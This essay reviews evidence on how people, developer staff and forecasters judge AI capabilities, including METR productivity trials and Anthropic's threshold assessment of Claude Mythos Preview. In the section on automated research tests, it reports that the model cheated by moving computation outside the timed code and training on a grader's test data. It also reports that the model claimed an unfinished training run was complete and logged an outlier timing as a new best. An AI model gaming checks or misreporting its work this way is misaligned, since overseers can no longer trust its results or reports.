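This would be a good way to judge a student. Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 10%. A strong student is six times as likely as a weak one to solve a hard problem, so after seeing the new student solve one, the teacher should be 86% sure the student is strong. If the student had solved an easy problem instead, the teacher should be only 54% sure.

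Suppose the teacher is judging a model that fails as often on problems people find easy as on problems they find hard. A strong model solves 90% of all problems and a weak one solves 70%. One success, whether on an easy or a hard problem, should raise the teacher's confidence that the model is strong from 50% to 56%. But a teacher who treats the model as a student will be 86% sure that it is strong after it solves a hard problem. The teacher will then expect it to solve 93% of easy problems, when the evidence supports only 81%.

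This mistake is separate from the selection effect and would mislead even a viewer who knew the developer had made only one attempt. Developers like to demonstrate their models on tasks that people find hard, so viewers who make this mistake will tend to overrate the models on easier tasks.

Silly mistakes have the opposite effect. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Half saw errors that a person might have made, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger errors, comparable to answering that question with a recommendation for baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answers as equally useless, but 49% of those who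 saw the more human errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Dewey's answers are mostly very useful, so the strange errors turned some parents away from a chatbot that could have helped them.

Practice only partly corrects this. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both sets of maths problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. The best policy was therefore to choose humans for the first set and the AI for the second. Making a model seem human apparently makes its strengths harder to learn. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants settled on the best policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the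 researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything.

These findings depend on models failing where people would not, which may be less true of newer models. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested GPT-4 and Google's Bard in August 2023. How hard people found a question explained 0.9% of the variation in GPT-4's results and 2.3% in Bard's. Both figures are small, but Bard clearly did worse on questions that people found harder. GPT-4 got nearly all the easy questions right, which left few failures in which to look for a pattern. Repeating the experiment with a frontier model from 2026 would require much harder questions, and these results don't show how well human difficulty would predict that model's failures.

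### Beliefs that carry over to the next task

People also tend to form one general opinion of an AI and apply it to everything. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own. Abilities do tend to be correlated across many models, and Epoch AI's index relies on this, but the correlation is a poor guide to one model's particular weaknesses.

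In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people's opinion of an AI on one task carries over to other tasks. They had 240 American adults work with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round they chose whether to rely on the AI, saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

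If a participant finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI, he or she began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error, which seems too strict. People who know that the same system will do both tasks may reasonably learn a little about one from the other. Some people also trust machines more than others, which could raise their ratings on every task. When the researchers allowed each participant a different baseline, the estimate fell from 4.3 points to 3.0.

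Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. For example, someone might put the AI's accuracy at 70% and hold this belief as firmly as if it came from five earlier answers. One wrong answer should then lower the estimate to 3.5/6, or about 58%. At the rate measured in the experiment, it would fall only to about 64%.

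This slowness is compatible with the strong reactions that Dreyfuss and Raux found, because the two experiments measured different things. People can give a hard success more weight than an easy one and still move too slowly on average. A striking demonstration of a new model could therefore create a strong first impression that later, ordinary results correct only gradually. However, neither experiment tested that sequence, and the AI that Biswas and colleagues used was a script.

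### Experts judging their own work

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public, and most had little time with the AI. The median participant in Vafa and colleagues' survey finished in 12 minutes. A professional evaluator spends days with a model, runs hundreds of tasks and counts the failures, which should prevent some of these mistakes. None of the experiments had professional evaluators judge an unreleased model, so we don't know how much better evaluators do.

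Ordinary experience with AI may not make people better at predicting what a model will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. The experiment concerned a model's choices, not its abilities, but it gives little reason to think that regular use is enough to teach people how a model differs from them.

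The best evidence on experts comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from these projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both frontier models at the time.

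On average, the programmers expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed that such a task had taken 80 minutes, but it had actually taken 119. Outside forecasters were even further off, although they stood to earn money for accuracy. Machine learning specialists expected 62 minutes and economists expected 61.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were long, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. One likely reason is that a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output.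 Some said that working this way took less effort, which may have made it feel faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the programmers were trading speed for ease.

The slowdown itself was specific to the setting. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and old, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that the same tools might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up work even in this setting.

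METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, pointed towards a speedup:

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast, first trial | 24% less | |
| Programmers' belief afterwards, first trial | 20% less | |
| Measured, first trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
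| Measured, second trial, returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Measured, second trial, new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR does not trust the estimates. Many programmers would no longer agree to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

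METR therefore has no reliable figure to replace the 19% slowdown. It thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, and that the new estimates are probably too low, because the missing people and tasks are those for which programmers expected AI to help most. Programmers' expectations about AI were badly wrong in the first trial, which gives some reason to doubt this argument. But it is supported by a reanalysis of the new data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, in which the blogger TFD (2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. Programmers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps them, even if they misjudge how much.

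Knowing about the first trial may make people more cautious. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff had learned from the first trial's result and gave more accurate estimates, but they may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

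## How a developer's own staff judge a new model

A developer's employees have an advantage over the volunteers in these experiments, because they spend weeks using an unreleased model for work they know well. The best-documented case is Anthropic's April 2026 judgment of whether Claude Mythos Preview could automate AI research. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Six weeks later, Anthropic published its answer in the model's system card, along with much of the evidence, and acknowledged how weak some of that evidence was.

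Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic wants the rule to catch the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, so it counts only acceleration caused by AI, not by hiring more people or buying more chips.

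Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed it either, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

### Tests that no longer rule anything out

A set of automated research tasks used to be enough to show that a model couldn't replace research staff, because earlier models failed at work that takes a research engineer a day. Mythos Preview and the models just before it no longer fail these tasks, so the tasks can't rule this out anymore. The table compares some of their results with what Anthropic thinks a skilled person could achieve in a given time.

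| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program for AI chips | 190 times | 399 times | 300 times in 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34 times | 52 times | 4 times in 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Write a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% in 40 hours |

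Only the compiler task still leaves a clear gap. Even the improvement over Opus 4.6 is hard to interpret, because Opus 4.6 had sped up the chip program 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, more than Mythos Preview did with the standard scaffold. Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. In one task it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those runs.

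Passing the tests does not show that the model can do research. Each task has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate, and models do best on such tasks. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a harder task, an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. The partner had little time for experiments, so it regarded the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. It also warned that answers to this problem were much easier to check than answers to most research questions.

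### A bend in the trend

Anthropic next asked whether its models had begun to improve faster. If they had not, AI could hardly be causing an acceleration. To measure this, the company built its own version of Epoch AI's index. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its values cannot be compared with Epoch's.

Anthropic plotted the index against time for its models that had set a new high. It chose one model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast in the later period. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

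A single unusual model can produce a range like that. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and each gains two points on the index until one gains eight. The early trend is one point a month. If the second line is fitted from the last ordinary model onward, it rises four points a month, so the ratio of the two slopes is 4. Starting the second line one model earlier gives a ratio of 2.5, and starting it two models earlier gives 1.9. The company has had one good release, which may or may not be the start of faster progress. Anthropic likewise said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

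The ratio also depends on which benchmarks go into the index, and Anthropic considered this choice the greatest source of uncertainty. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. To get error bars, the company recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the result depends on particular benchmarks in the collection, but not how it would change with benchmarks that Anthropic did not track. Lewis's objection that such scales lack equal units also applies, because a ratio of slopes compares gains at different levels of the scale.

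Still, Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upward and looked for the cause. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains, who said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially valuable research. It gave external reviewers more information. Researchers are well placed to know how they made a discovery, but they have a stake in whether they or their software get the credit.

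Anthropic also argued that the bend is weak evidence about Mythos Preview itself, because any AI help in building it must have come from older models. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more. Redwood considers this a fairly minor flaw in Anthropic's argument. It is minor if the interviews are right, but if they are wrong, the bend is a reason for more concern about Mythos Preview.

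In the system card for the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that their abilities in AI research were on the expected trendline. The bend looks more like a single jump than a continuing acceleration, although a trendline that already includes Mythos Preview is steeper than the old one.

### What eighteen colleagues thought

Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months' work on its scaffold.

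Eighteen people is a very small sample. If they were drawn at random from the research staff, one positive answer would be consistent with between 0.1% and 27% of the staff holding that view. Anthropic suspected that clarifying the question in conversation would have lowered the numbers, as it had with the previous model, but did not hold such conversations this time. They might have corrected a real misunderstanding, but they might also have shown respondents which answer the company expected. If interviewers follow up only with the optimists, the average is also unlikely to rise.

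The respondents' reasons are more useful than a count of their votes for finding out whether a model can do a job. They reported that the model was worse than a junior colleague at managing a vague task over a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its work, following instructions and judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Someone who assigns the model a week's work and has to fix the results will notice these weaknesses quickly, but none of them would show up clearly in a test with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

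### What a fourfold gain means

In another survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean of about four times was the figure that attracted the most attention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, adds that 130 people from the research teams took part in March and that the median answer was also about four times. METR describes the survey as a poll on Slack, the messaging service the company uses.

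A larger sample makes the average more precise, but doesn't correct for who chose to answer or what they believed. People who use AI heavily may be more likely to respond to a poll about it, and in METR's survey of technical workers, heavy users reported larger gains. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of its questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated how much more valuable their work had become. Employees of an AI company have further reasons for optimism, since they are judging their own product and may own shares in the company. When the June figures came out, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public.

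The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on meetings and thinking, which AI doesn't speed up, and the other 20 hours directing agents that do what would have taken 140 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 160 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report a fourfold gain. But without AI, the researcher would have done only the most useful 20 hours' worth of the hands-on work and skipped the rest. If that part contains half the value of all the hands-on work, AI has doubled the value of the hands-on work but not of the meetings and thinking, so the week as a whole is less than twice as valuable.

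Anthropic tried to exclude tasks that people would have skipped without AI by asking about output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still count those tasks. In METR's own survey, the median estimate was a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of people's work.

Redwood Research proposes a stricter definition of acceleration. AI gives a company a fourfold acceleration if the company would be just as happy to give up AI and have everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. By this definition, Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gives an acceleration of about 1.55 times.

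### From faster people to faster research

Even if AI really made the staff four times as fast, AI progress would not be four times as fast, partly because the slow steps limit the speed of the whole process. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Making half the work ten times faster, for example, speeds up the whole only 1.8 times. At Anthropic, engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck.

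Research also needs computing power, because people have to test promising ideas in large experiments, and faster researchers do not make the chips run faster. Redwood represents this with a production function. If the staff work *L* times as fast and the chips stay the same, research on better methods goes *L*^*a* times as fast, where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much depends on people. Redwood also assumes that better methods account for two-thirds of AI progress and that the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Total progress is then

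⅔ × *L*^*a* + ⅓

times as fast as before. Redwood's best guess for *a* is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

| Value of *a* | Progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.76 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.09 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic also estimated that progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that would cross its threshold. But it claimed that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain staff reported. In Redwood's model, this requires *a* to be about 0.25, lower than any value Redwood thinks plausible. With *a* at 0.55, a 40-fold productivity gain would make progress more than five times as fast.

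Either Anthropic has a very different model of how research works, which Redwood would like to see, or the survey's "four times" does not measure how much faster people do their whole job. The second explanation is easier to believe. If the real acceleration was near Redwood's guess of 1.55 times, the formula implies that progress was about 1.2 times as fast, far below the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion would then hold, but for a simpler reason than the one it gave, which is that the staff had overestimated their gain.

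In June, Anthropic partly agreed. It still found a gain of about four times plausible, but expected the true figure for March to be somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate such gains. Anthropic was more sceptical of another figure in the same essay, that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and said it almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

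In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. The rise in reported productivity from 1.5 times to about four times is probably too large to come only from a change in mood or wording, especially as the newer model also did much better on tests. Still, two self-reports are weak evidence for anything more than the direction of change.

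### Discoveries that got smaller

During the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several specific claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the whole timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

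The winner's curse would make some contributions look smaller on follow-up even if staff were good judges on average, because people announce the ones that look largest. Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, which is a related bias. If a researcher had mistaken the model's solution for their own idea, there would have been no claim to investigate. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that first impressions of spectacular successes are too favorable, but it doesn't show whether staff overrated the model's total contribution.

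In November 2026, Willison published a transcript of the video that Anthropic made for investors before its stock market listing. In it, co-founder Tom Brown says that adapting Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that Mythos got it running on AMD's chips in three days with "basically no human intervention". This may well be accurate, because the task has a clear goal and the result is easy to test. But before comparing three days with months, one would want to know who planned the approach and how much of the earlier work on other chips the model could reuse, because details of this kind reduced the claims made in the spring.

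### A judgment that is hard to show

Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience, rather than on these measurements, when it decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, had tried to automate that work with it, and had found it nowhere near able to replace them, especially the senior staff. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the safety policy, reached this view by talking to employees and observing how research was going.

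Anthropic concedes that it is hard to make the basis for this legible to outsiders. Any task precise enough to serve as a formal test is one that the model does very well. The company therefore published some examples of failures:

- A user asked for a tutorial on chip programming and found one factual error after another, even after twice requesting a fact-check. The model also reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.
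- Asked whether Anthropic's own software interface accepts two user messages in a row, the model gave two confident and contradictory explanations. It could have settled the question with a single test, which it ran only when the user told it to.
- After optimising a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

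Claude searched for these examples and people then checked them. Anthropic chose them because they were representative and easy to share. Selected failures can't show how often the model fails, but they make the complaint specific. The model could usually find the right answer when someone told it to check, but it often didn't check otherwise. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, describes the model as highly capable but "not fully reliable" on many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days.

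A developer that wants to impress investors has reason to exaggerate what its model can do. Anthropic also had reason to find that its model could not automate research, because the opposite finding would have raised awkward questions about whether the safeguards were adequate. Staff may be reluctant to conclude that a model could replace them. None of this shows that the judgment was wrong, and I see no better evidence available at the time than the experience of the people doing the work. But outsiders had to take the decisive part of the judgment on trust.

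### The measures that followed

Anthropic could often avoid the question for its next releases. The May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could rely on its earlier assessment. In July, Anthropic likewise judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons are reasonable, but any mistake in the original judgment carries over to the later one.

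Mythos 5 needed a new assessment. Anthropic placed it well below the company's human engineers in automated AI research, and METR's testing was consistent with this. By August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment, the ability that staff found most lacking. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

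The researchers had gone wrong in every case, which made them easier to beat. Anthropic also checked 127 other moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moments were equally common, a model with these results would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind is, so the test is better for comparing models with each other than with people.

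In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work Claude led does not directly measure how much faster the work went. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work without taking up any human time, people could finish the rest in 74% of the original time, or 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup would be smaller if Claude mostly led projects that nobody would otherwise have started, and larger if it also helped with the other 74% of the work.

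Staff surveyed in March reported a fourfold gain in productivity, although Claude had led almost none of the work in February. Both can be true, because a model can be a very useful assistant without leading the work, and most staff had Mythos Preview for only the last few days of February. The reported gain did not mean that the model was doing most of the research.

OpenAI set itself a different goal: an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announces that the company now has such a system. This is a similar but lower standard than the entry-level employee in Anthropic's survey. Anthropic's staff had marked Mythos Preview down for its handling of vague tasks, which OpenAI's definition leaves out, so Mythos Preview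 might have met that definition in April.

OpenAI relied more on records of what staff did than on their opinions. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure counts the agents' work whether or not they solved the problem. OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The calculation left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include much of the vaguest work.

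Staff spending on AI also suggests what they think of a model. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, up from modest use at the start of the year. Willison noticed that the figure had jumped in late July and guessed that this was when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers showed a strong preference for the new model well before the public could try it, although they may have used it more freely because they weren't spending their own money.

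OpenAI also counted requests for help. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. This evidence did not depend on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, and nobody had an obvious reason to exaggerate the decline. It suggests that agents had become good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, which is a narrower claim than a fourfold gain in productivity and much easier to believe.

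## What outside experts forecast before the results came in

After a model's release, people easily misremember what they expected, which makes it hard to judge whether its results are surprising. Forecasts written down in advance avoid this problem. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2022, and enough of them can now be checked to show whether they tended to be too high or too low.

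### A tournament just before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held a tournament that ended in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups debated for four months and neither changed the other's views much.

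By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI tests, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
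| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 2.3%, because such events should happen about once in 43 times, but four unlikely outcomes are stronger evidence of a mistake. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 under the experts'. They were not independent, because anyone who thought language models would improve slowly would have got all four wrong. The errors in the table therefore seem to come mainly from one large mistake about the pace of progress.

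The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but it did not beat the rule either. The rule was hard to beat partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

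### A year of forecasts by enthusiasts

For 2025 there is a larger set of benchmark forecasts from people who follow AI closely. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

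| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
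| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of the 2022 participants, though it had to forecast only one year ahead. Its largest error was on Cybench. Some forecasters had assumed the benchmark would be hard without extrapolating from the trend in its scores, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny.

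The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Forecasters reasoned that companies were training their models hard for this test and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly sound and is slightly puzzled that the best score stopped near 81%. Together, the many models Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have solved 87% of the problems.

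Some of the best-known believers in rapid progress were also too optimistic that year. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a sudden surge in abilities. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of its members did worst on RE-Bench and another did worst on SWE-bench Verified, each time because they predicted too much progress.

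### The expert panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 members, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. For most quantities, members give a central estimate and a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome.

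In the first survey, the organisers told members that the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath was 19%. The median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Members of the public predicted 27%, 38% and 50%.

The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. At least three-quarters of the experts gave central estimates of 37.5% or less, which was too low, but the score fell within the median expert's range, which reached 41.3%. The 2030 forecast already looks much further off. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, a set of harder problems that the panel's question left out. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that a model would reach 80% on the first three tiers before the end of 2026.

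Experts with low forecasts wrote that the fastest progress was over, or that there was too little high-quality mathematical writing to train on. One mathematician called language models "linguistic pattern-replication machines" that lacked the creativity for advanced mathematics. Experts with high forecasts replied that models which reason at length before answering were still new, and that a computer can check a mathematical answer and reward the model for getting it right. At least on this benchmark, the experts with high forecasts had the better argument.

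In a November and December 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, when the previous best models had solved one each. With so few problems, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the experts may have underestimated the model's ability by less than the score suggests.

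In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. The best model at the time had a horizon of 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

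Extending the trend would have given a higher forecast. AISI calculates from METR's data that this horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The remaining eight months of 2026 left time for about two more doublings, which would take it to around six hours. The same trend would reach eight hours early in 2027, but the median expert expected that in 2030. The experts may have had good reasons to expect the trend to slow, but so far their forecasts have been too cautious.

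Even people who relied on trends were raising their forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two members shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Another forecaster extended the long-run trend in METR's horizon at 50% reliability, which was then about five hours, and got a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours to allow for recent acceleration. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay written a month later, gives these numbers.

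LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved only one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude.

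Some experts had given low numbers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The panel's question required only a credible report of a solution from the institute that awards the prize, not a prize win, so these experts may have forecast the wrong event. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), set a higher bar by requiring the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer was December 2033, though only 14 people had answered.

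### Test scores and effects in the world

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, especially when looking several years ahead. Their record on AI's real-world effects is shorter and more mixed. The AI Digest group expected about half the revenue that the companies achieved, but more than three times as much public concern as there turned out to be.

Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, included an August 2024 estimate for OpenAI, and the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But most of the error came from underestimating growth. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the old figure gives $14.1 billion, and tripling the newer one gives $19.2 billion.

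The same group also forecast OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. It gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. It gave only a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give much useful help to people with little training. These ratings reflect what models can do in tests, so they are not evidence of harm in the world.

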